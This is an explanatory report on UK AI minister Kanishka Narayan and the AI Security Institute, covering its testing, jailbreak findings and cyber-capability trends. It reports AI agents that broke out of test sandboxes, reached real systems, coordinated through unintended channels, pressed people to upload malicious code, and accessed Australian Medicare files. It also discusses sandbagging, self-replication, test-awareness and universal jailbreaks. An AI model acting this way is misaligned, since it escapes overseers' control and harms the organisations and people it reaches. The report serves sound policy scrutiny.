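# Kanishka Narayan on the AI Security Institute and frontier AI risk

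## Narayan's post and the purpose of the Institute

Kanishka Narayan is the British government's Minister for Artificial Intelligence. He has been the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales, since July 2024 and was previously a venture capitalist, according to Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). On 7 September 2025 he became a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), responsible for AI and online safety. His brief included the AI Security Institute, a team of government scientists who test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their defences. He has answered for the Institute in Parliament ever since, first from DSIT and now from the Cabinet Office.

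The move came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished DSIT. The official list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) gives Narayan's post as Minister of State for AI, held jointly in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It also states that he "will attend Cabinet". A minister who attends sits in on the meetings without being a full member. Narayan is the first AI minister to do so, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary he had worked under, left the government in the same reshuffle.

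The government's *Machinery of Government changes* split DSIT's work among three departments. The culture department took online safety and telecoms, the business department took science and innovation, and the Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the Institute. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the Taskforce and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of DSIT "a mistake" and warned of confusion unless Burnham made clear who was responsible for what. Narayan gave up online safety and took on AI in public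 services, which had been another minister's job.

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that month, where governments agreed that the safety of advanced AI was a shared responsibility. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers laid before Parliament, gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

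They gave two reasons for a state body. First, developers already tested their own models, but to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, some tests require secret knowledge. Someone who checks whether a model can help make a nerve agent has to know how to make one, and governments do not share that knowledge with companies.

Ministers wanted the scientists to find out whether a model makes it easier to mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and to probe safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting outside its limits. Testers attack safeguards much as a criminal would, and the most serious thing they can find is a universal jailbreak, a single way of getting round the safeguards across many requests. Another subject was loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. That worry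 is more pressing with AI agents because they use digital tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The paper also listed effects on society for the Institute to study, with examples including biased outputs and discrimination.

That last item was dropped when the Institute changed its name. On 14 February 2025, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would deal with bias and freedom of speech. He told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models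 from any country, and he set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Loss of control stayed within the remit, and Kyle cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves".

On the same day Kyle issued a written statement, a policy announcement that a minister publishes to Parliament without a debate. In it he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). The founding paper had included bias and discrimination in the Institute's early testing, so Kyle was narrowing the Institute's remit as well as renaming it, though he may have been right about where the staff spent their time.

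Narayan was not a minister then. When Onwurah asked him about the name on 25 February 2026, at the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he warned her that he would "largely pass on second-hand information". He said that AI increasingly had implications for national security and that the government wanted the Institute to keep those in mind. He was sure the name also affected the Institute's ability to attract "particular types of talent", a reason Kyle had given in neither the letter nor the written statement, and pointed out that its new leaders had backgrounds in national security assessment. He did not mention bias or free speech. He also described a team whose work had shifted towards national security, whereas Kyle had described one whose priorities had never changed. Because Narayan's account was largely second-hand,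 it is weak evidence of why Kyle acted. It is better evidence of what Narayan values in the Institute, since he went on to call national security expertise "a very important function to have inside government".

### No power to block a model

The Institute tests many models before their release, but only with the developers' agreement. In 2023 ministers wrote that it was "not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Developers' cooperation also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished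 their own reviews, and the Institute regained access after 17 days.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate, or division, of a government department and has no separate legal existence. Its website still named DSIT as the parent department after DSIT had ceased to exist.

If the scientists find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot stop the release. British regulators mostly cannot either. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that three regulators had appeared before the committee and that none had the power to refuse approval to a new AI product. He accepted this and replied that most British regulation deals with harms after the event. The government regulates AI at the point of use, which means that each sector's regulator applies existing law to uses of AI in that sector, and nobody licenses the model itself. In *AI Safety*,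 a debate on 10 December 2025, Narayan (2025) endorsed this approach for "the vast majority of AI". His critics press him hardest on whether Parliament should instead put the Institute on a statutory footing, with powers and duties set by an Act in place of voluntary cooperation.

### What Narayan says the Institute is for

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to make artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) safe. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the Institute's role is "to build an evidence base on these risks" so that the government can prepare for them. He named two of those risks, help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. On 5 March, in another reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the government had established the Institute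 to deepen its understanding of frontier AI risks.

At the committee hearing, Narayan explained how the Institute's evidence leads to action. The Institute studies a model early and works with its developer to reduce the risks. It also shares its findings across government, for example with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and ministers then act where they think more action is "merited and appropriate". In the December debate he had emphasised the developers' role, telling MPs that companies used the Institute's findings to strengthen safeguards in areas such as cyber tasks and biological weapons.

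Narayan also wants the state to employ its own scientists, not just buy evidence from universities or auditing firms, though he does want a bigger British market for AI auditing. When an MP asked on 20 May 2026 how the government was making sure that companies develop AI responsibly, Narayan first mentioned "building deep capability in Government, with the AI Security Institute", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute then had roughly 100 employees, with backgrounds in the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By October he was blunter about the reason. The government "cannot rely solely on the companies" that build advanced AI to judge its dangers and keep them in check, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

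Narayan (2026) drew a historical parallel in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave at Imperial College London on the same day, 12 October. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes institutions "with deep expertise to act" as well as new laws. This is a good argument for the state to employ experts, but the parallel fits the Institute less well in its current form, because the inspectors had Acts of Parliament to enforce and the Institute has none.

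By then he was also giving the Institute jobs beyond gathering evidence. It is helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and he expects it to shape international thinking on technical standards as Britain prepares to chair the G20 in 2027.

### How much of this is his own view

Written answers, such as those of January and March, are ministers' published replies to questions from members of Parliament. Officials usually draft them, so they leave less room for a minister's own views than some other records do. An MP had addressed the January question to the Secretary of State, and Narayan replied because AI was his part of the department. Kyle had used similar wording a year earlier, when he told Onwurah that the Institute would build up "a scientific basis of evidence" for policymakers. The "evidence base" is best read as a departmental line that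 Narayan inherited and was content to repeat.

Written statements use the same official voice. The Cabinet Office issued the one of 12 October, and Baroness Twycross, a junior minister there, also made it in the House of Lords. Press releases deserve the least weight. When Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, moved to a new role in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) included a paragraph in Narayan's name that called the Institute "world leading". Sometimes, though, official text borrows Narayan's own words. On his promotion he posted on X that AI is "likely the most significant technology in human history", a remark that appears in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The government's press release on the AI Taskforce soon attributed the same words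 to him.

Committee evidence is closer to Narayan's own view, because members ask follow-up questions that officials cannot fully prepare him for. In February he was open about the limits of what he knew, and several times declined to answer for colleagues' departments. The transcript is uncorrected, so neither he nor the members had had a chance to fix mistakes, and its exact wording should be treated with some caution. Exchanges in the Commons fall somewhere between, since a minister opens with a prepared answer and then has to improvise. The December debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs hold debates without a vote, and the minister's closing speech mixes prepared policy with replies to what members had just said.

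Interviews allow the same freedom, but readers get only what the journalist chose to print, sometimes secondhand. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026), for example, reports on an interview that Narayan gave to *Fortune* magazine. The Imperial College speech is available as a transcript of what he said on the day, without the party-political passages, which the government cuts from its website.

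Narayan published an article in *The Times* in September 2026 that stated government policy, although it appeared under his own name. He sent a copy to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, and in the covering letter Narayan (2026) described the article as setting out "the Government's approach to AI regulation".

Ministers in the House of Lords also answer questions about the Institute. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one told peers on 16 June 2026 that the Institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their release. Narayan should be held to his own similar claim about Mythos, which he made in the Commons four weeks earlier.

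## What he says the Institute does and finds

Narayan says developers give the Institute a model before release and then fix the weaknesses it reports. In a written answer to an MP on 27 March 2026, he said the Institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies "such as OpenAI and Anthropic" had dealt with before release, but he gave no count or example.

Some of the Institute's tests are question sets or hacking exercises that a computer marks. In others, experts try to break through a model's safeguards. The Institute also runs experiments in which some volunteers attempt a scientific task with a model's help while others have only the internet.

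### Access before release

In the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025, Narayan told MPs that the Institute "has tested over 30 models at the frontier of development". The figure was accurate, but it was not limited to pre-release tests. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the Institute tests models both before and after deployment, and its scientists say they had access before public release only "in some cases". Narayan did not say how many of the models were tested before release.

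In May 2026 he told the Commons about the Institute's early access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Institute's published results confirm that it tested a version called Mythos Preview before release. It then received a newer version of the model, which did better on the cyber tests. A developer can therefore improve a model considerably after the Institute has tested it, so one round of pre-release testing may understate what the model can later do.

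By 12 October, Narayan had announced that the Institute's scientists were evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he had no results to report yet. He said ministers had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. The Institute had, however, lost that access for 17 days in September.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute published the fullest public account of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025 after two years of testing. Narayan welcomed it in the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. He said the report put "evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI", and that the Institute was working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models were "widely used".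 That standard is looser than the one in his March answer, which was "prior to release".

These are the main figures in the release, with what the Institute measured in each case.

| Headline | Earlier result | 2025 result | What the Institute measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% | Average success of the best models on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in code |
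| Hour-long software tasks | Below 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% | Success on well-defined tasks that experts thought would take a person at least an hour |
| Time to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | An expert's effort against two systems, for biological misuse only |
| Length of cyber tasks | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour | Human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time |

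The Institute defines "apprentice" inconsistently, as less than a year of experience in its summary and as one to three years in its glossary. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete any expert-level cyber tasks, which typically call for more than ten years of experience. The government understated this as "up to 10 years" in its press release, but it also omitted that models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. The Institute published results for the first three of nine targets on a simulated network, and success rates were low on the second and third.

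In biology and chemistry, models outscored people with PhDs on the Institute's hard, open-ended questions, on which the experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The more worrying result is that people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. The release went further and said non-experts were succeeding at lab work "previously" out of their reach. The Institute did report that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but the 4.7 figure is for writing the instructions, which is easier than carrying them out.

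### The 40-fold figure

The release's most optimistic claims are about safeguards. The government wrote in it that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement", and that "huge strides are being made".

The arithmetic is right, but the figure comes from a single comparison of two leading models released six months apart. The Institute did not name them or describe them as successive generations of one product. It tested requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The expert got past the first model's safeguards by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. Both attacks succeeded, and the Institute found that its jailbreaks generally extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar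 model with no safeguards.

Elsewhere the AI Security Institute found much less progress. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, and it was often much easier to break a model's defences on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were even harder to protect. Differences in capability explained less than 10% of the differences in models' resistance to attack. The most important factor was how much effort the company had put into its defences.

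The government conceded in the release that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. But the Institute does not publish which companies do badly, so its findings put little public pressure on them. When Narayan said in the release that the Institute's work would "raise standards across the sector", he was relying on what its scientists tell developers in private.

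The 40-fold figure is also dated, because hours of expert labour are a weaker measure of protection once an attacker can automate the work. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its running list of publications.

### What the tests could not show

The government wrote that no models in the Institute's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour", which was too broad because the Institute's finding covered only two behaviours. The Institute had no evidence that models spontaneously tried to copy themselves to other computers, or that they deliberately did badly in tests to hide what they could do (known as sandbagging). It had run an automated check for sandbagging on more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none, but warned that the check could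 miss some kinds. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

The scientists also tested whether models could copy themselves if they tried. On 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did worst at the later steps, and in December 2025 the Institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But in July 2026 the Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it later disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations.

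The press release said the Trends Report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of the risks AI then posed in the real world. All the results come from controlled tests. They could overstate what a model can do outside the laboratory, where cost, delays and practical obstacles may limit it. They could also understate its abilities, since the Institute often cannot retrain a model for a task and does not always give it as much computing power as an attacker might. Two weeks of work on the tools and instructions given to one model raised its cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points.

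### How fast the cyber figures are growing

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan (2026) reported that frontier models could reliably handle ever longer cyber tasks, with the length doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. The earlier Trends Report had put the doubling time at roughly eight months.

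The difference between doubling every eight months and every five grows quickly. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for an eight-month doubling and about 5.3 for a five-month one. The Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. At the slower rate, that task length would rise to about 45 minutes after one year and roughly two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would rise to nearly an hour and a half after one year and more than seven hours after two.

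Narayan took his figure from the AI Security Institute's May paper, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, so he rounded towards slower growth. The two rates are broadly comparable, because both come from the Institute's own cyber tasks and it treats the second as an update of the first. The chart in the Trends Report shows tasks that models complete half the time, while the May figure requires success 80% of the time. However, the Institute had earlier found an eight-month doubling time at both levels.

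Narayan's two sets of figures cover different periods. The December chart runs from 2023, while the newer rate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. Leaving out the slower early years may account for some of the gap. The Institute had also described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, but the government left that qualification out of its press release. The figures therefore do not show that progress suddenly sped up between December and September.

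The May estimate also has weaknesses. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can barely measure the newest models. To keep results comparable, the Institute limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the Institute cannot calculate a task length. It later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

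Outside researchers have nevertheless reached rates similar to Narayan's "five months". The AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, an American research non-profit. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models alongside ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

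The limitation on multi-stage attacks has largely gone too. By May 2026 the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the Institute's simulated network attacks. It completed the first, which has 32 steps, in six out of ten attempts and the second in three out of ten. The networks had no active defenders, and the model began with a foothold inside, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-run company.

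Pre-release testing also provides less lead time than it used to. In July 2026 the Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A developer can fix a closed model's safeguards after the Institute reports a weakness, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

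The Institute's latest assessment of safeguards is much less positive than "huge strides". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the Institute's 29 November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, in which it wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read out another passage at a committee hearing, transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, the Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

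### Research, staff and money

The Institute pays for research as well as testing. Its largest research funding scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems pursue the goals people set for them, without harmful side effects. It launched with over £15 million. In February 2026 the Institute announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought the total to £27 million. Narayan used that figure in his March answer and correctly attributed it to "a funding consortium", as not all of the money comes from the government.

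The best available figure for the Institute as a whole is £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports as its share of DSIT's settlement in the June 2025 Spending Review. Spending reviews set multi-year budgets, so this figure covers more than one year. Narayan gave no budget for the Institute in his statements of September and October 2026.

In October, Narayan said the Institute had "more than 100 technical specialists", which agrees with the figure DSIT published in its annual report for 2025–26. The technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. In December 2025, the government claimed that the Institute had the biggest testing team of any state-backed AI body, but gave no comparison.

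### Two answers that left the question open

Narayan has been less informative when MPs ask how good the Institute's knowledge is. In February 2026 one asked what assessment his department had made of the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan replied on 5 March by restating the Institute's purpose. He added that it worked with companies and the national security community, and that part of its role was to make the evaluation of risk "more scientifically rigorous and reliable". He did not say whether the modelling was adequate, or whether anyone had assessed it. He could have cited the list of limitations in the Trends Report. The Institute had also just revised its estimate of cyber progress from eight months to 4.7, but it did not publish the new figure until May, and it is unclear whether he had seen it.

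In the other, more specific question, an MP asked what mechanisms gave the Institute systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water. In his answer, Narayan made his claim about vulnerabilities fixed before release. He described developers sharing information with the Institute, and the Institute sharing its insights with government departments. The Institute would not learn of a failure at a power station or a water company by either route unless the developer heard of it first. Narayan named no mechanism for operators to report incidents, and did not admit that there was none.

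His later statements suggest that the gap was real. In September he announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October he told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could help with identifying and reporting near misses.

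## How he describes the risks

In his first months as minister, Narayan described loss of control over AI as a possibility that experts took seriously. By September 2026 he was telling Parliament about AI agents that had got out of their tests and into real-world systems.

### The early written answers

In December 2025 an MP asked whether the government had considered guarding against autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Narayan replied that models could behave in unintended ways, and that the possibility of this leading to loss of control is "taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He did not say whether ministers agreed with the experts, or how likely ministers thought loss of control was.

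In his January answer on artificial general intelligence, Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about the idea, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". He said the government was preparing for "very rapid AI progress", which could transform society and national security. He was firmer than in his December answer because he was now speaking for the government. He discussed how capable AI might become but said little about what might go wrong.

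Another MP then asked how the department defined loss of control, and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied on 5 March but answered neither question. He repeated that many experts took the possibility seriously, left out the phrase about close attention, and moved on to the Institute's research and the Alignment Project. The omission may mean nothing, since officials probably drafted the answer. He added that the Institute studies models' "propensity" to misbehave as well as their ability to evade control, which is a useful distinction because a model might be able to escape and never try, or try and fail.

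Without a definition, "loss of control" could mean an agent that ignores its instructions until someone switches it off, or a system that nobody can switch off. Departments that interpret the term differently will disagree about whether an incident has happened and who should deal with it. When Narayan reported real incidents six months later, he did not use the term.

### India, Bletchley and "some radically new magical thing"

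Narayan spoke more freely when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, just after returning from an AI summit in New Delhi. Lord Rook asked him about the state of the international conversation on AI safety. Narayan called the 2023 Bletchley summit "a remarkable moment of UK leadership" and praised the previous government for it, but he described the conversation there as "very insular, elite". He said about 250 people had gone to Bletchley to talk about "super long-term risk" and the opportunities of AI, while 250,000, including faith leaders, had gone to the Indian summit.

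He preferred the discussion in India, where governments had talked about child safety and violence against women and girls, harms that people were already suffering. He called this "a very helpful shift" from abstract questions about the distant future. It was a natural view for a minister whose brief then included online safety. However, the size of a summit doesn't show which risks are the most serious. Narayan had not given up on the longer-term work either, since he had helped to launch the *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

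At the same hearing, Narayan played down the novelty of AI. When Chi Onwurah challenged him for comparing it to other general-purpose statistical methods, he replied that people should not think of AI as "some radically new magical thing". He called it "a pretty significant advance in capability" but said the underlying method was not novel. He answered "Sure" when Onwurah said that AI might not be radically new as a technology, "but its impacts are new".

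Onwurah made the stronger argument in this exchange. Narayan was using the comparison to argue that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. That works well enough for a biased recruitment tool, but it is much less helpful for AI agents, which, unlike a linear regression, can spend two days on a task and look for a way round the controls.

When Lord Murray asked whether the courts and regulators could cope with harm on a massive scale, Narayan said he feared that offenders would automate faster than defenders. Onwurah asked if he was confident that the UK could handle frontier systems, given that the Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. He said he worried about this, as he did about other risks in his portfolio, and would not claim to be "deeply confident", but the Institute's expertise and its work with developers gave him "some assurance".

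### What the agents did in the summer of 2026

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute itself all reported incidents in which AI agents went well beyond what their operators intended. Narayan described them in his written statement of 7 September. In each case people had set an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The agent alone determined how to go about it. According to the statement, agents had:

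- got round technical controls, in one case by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment;
- gained access to real-world systems that they were not supposed to reach;
- set up unintended channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case involving hundreds of agents over several days;
- tried to get real people to do things their operators had not intended, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

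Narayan asked MPs to see these incidents in context. All of them arose in testing or development environments meant to probe or improve what the models could do. In some cases the testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and the Institute had given its agents internet access by design. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and kept acting as if they were in one even after they reached the real internet.

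That context is a good reason not to treat the incidents as a measure of how often agents misbehave in everyday use. It gives less reason to think they couldn't, because ordinary employers also misconfigure their systems and set impossible tasks, and most know far less about AI agents than the Institute does. The confusion about simulations is also a problem in itself, because an agent that treats a real organisation as part of an exercise can harm it even if nobody intended harm.

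Narayan concluded that highly capable models had been running without strong enough controls, and that the controls would have to improve as the models did. If capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to "secure, control, or reliably direct them", he wrote, this could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security". In March he had only reported that experts took loss of control seriously, but here he explained how it could happen and gave recent examples. His warning was still conditional. He gave a figure for how fast cyber capabilities were growing but none for progress in controlling the models, so MPs could not tell from the statement which was advancing faster.

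### Would good practice have prevented the incidents?

Narayan wrote in the statement that existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". By good practice he meant the security measures and technical controls that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, advises, along with comprehensive monitoring. But towards the end he wrote that the risk was "not confined to those with weak or no defences", because in each incident the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions.

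The two claims are compatible if they are about different organisations. Better controls at the developers would have contained the agents, while the organisations the agents reached had met their standards and the agents got in anyway. If that is what Narayan meant, a hospital can follow every rule and still depend on the care taken by an AI developer it has never dealt with. He may instead have counted the developers among "the organisations affected". In that case the developers had met the required standards too, and those standards fall well short of good practice.

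"Almost certainly" is also a strong phrase for a claim that Narayan did not support incident by incident. The claim is hardest to support for the previously unknown vulnerability, because nobody can patch a flaw that nobody has found. Prevention would have depended on another layer of defence, such as monitoring that caught the agent in time. The NCSC had published its practical advice on deploying agents securely only in August, and was still working on formal guidance and standards. Anyone running agents earlier in the summer therefore had less guidance than the word "existing" implies.

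The Institute's response gives the claim some support. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and began to tighten internet access, monitor its tests in real time and isolate its agents more securely. These are familiar measures that it could have taken earlier. But this is worrying, because if two leading AI companies and the government's own testing body did not have good enough controls, less expert organisations are unlikely to do better.

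### The order in which he ranks the risks

Later in September Narayan had to respond to a much more extreme warning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that the post had been seen 175 million times when *Fortune* asked Narayan about it at the Labour Party conference. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* gives this as his estimate of a threat to the whole species within ten years. Coxon was describing what his colleagues believed, whereas Hubinger was giving his own estimate, which can only be a personal judgement because there are no comparable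 events from which to calculate a probability.

Narayan told Ahmed that when people in the labs say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He said countries had to "harden and build" their defences, because the risks had grown and testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was "much more focused on risks today". He listed the general rise in cyber risk to people and organisations, then the spread of tools that increase the danger of biological and chemical harm, and then models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do". He said the "logical loops" needed to turn this into a question of human survival were "quite significant and severe".

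Narayan ranks the risks by how immediate they are. A ranking by expected harm could be very different, since even a small chance of extinction might outweigh many cyberattacks. He would presumably reply with his "logical loops" argument, that too many things would have to go wrong first. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on numbers he did not give.

Suppose extinction requires three steps: a model acts against people's wishes, permanently escapes their control, and gains the means to kill everyone. If each step has a 20% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 12.5%, which is above Hubinger's 10%. So a person can agree with Narayan that there are several steps and still agree with Hubinger about the risk. Narayan had also just reported agents that exceeded their instructions and, in one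 case, broke out of containment. Those were limited failures in test conditions, far from a permanent escape, but they make the early steps less speculative than "logical loops" suggests.

The argument also covers only models that act on their own. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, had said that weekend that AI in the wrong hands was powerful enough to "cause a billion deaths", according to Ahmed. Such a catastrophe would require a malicious person and a capable model, but not a loss of control.

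Three days after the *Fortune* article, Narayan complained in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) and said the government must find a middle ground between "doomerism" and "boomerism". Calling for a middle ground between pessimism and optimism tells us the mood he wanted, but not how large he thought the risks were. Westminster was also an odd target for the complaint, because the most frightening predictions that autumn were coming from inside the AI companies.

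### The Imperial College speech

On 12 October Narayan told an audience at Imperial College that the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and had to build machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He said the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings "extremely seriously". He responded to these predictions of catastrophe by turning first to present harms, as he had in February. He said the government's responsibility began with "protecting people from new social harms", and talked about the ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent and the social media ban for under-16s.

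He was more pessimistic about cyber security. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported his view that a major attack on the UK, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, was "likely, if not inevitable". In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files in June on a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*. OpenAI did not tell Australian officials until September, when it said its models "took actions we did not intend". There was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

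If Narayan expects that sort of breach, the first and third risks on his *Fortune* list overlap, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can cause a cyber incident without any hostile attacker. His forecast is hard to prove wrong, since he gave no date and did not say how serious the damage would be. Even so, its tone is very different from that of the September statement, which emphasized how preventable the summer's incidents had been.

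He also told developers, in a remark Carrillo quotes, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Even if he could enforce this, a company could still lose control of an agent in its own laboratory. The rule would not have stopped the incidents he described in September, because those happened during testing and development.

Some of the change since February was only in tone. "Super intelligence" is a much grander term than "an algorithmic method that is not novel", but he did not say whether or why he had changed his mind about the technology. Taking warnings "extremely seriously" is stronger than saying experts take them seriously, but it does not commit him to a view on how likely they are to come true.

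Two changes were more substantial. In February he had treated the Institute's work as a source of assurance, but by September he thought testing was "clearly insufficient". He had also stopped treating uncontrolled AI, one of the dangers discussed at Bletchley, as a question for the distant future. He still preferred to deal with present dangers, but his list of "risks today" now included models that exceed their instructions.

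### Extinction again

In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If he is right, Narayan's forecast came true in its general form in about six weeks, though an attack carried out with AI tools differs from a stray agent. Burnham also warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control.

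Narayan then went further than he had in *Fortune*. On 2 December, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), a Press Association report, said he had "suggested he is worried" about the possibility of human extinction. According to *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026), he told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried". Powell was retelling another journalist's column, so Narayan's exact words are less certain than the fact that he expressed concern.

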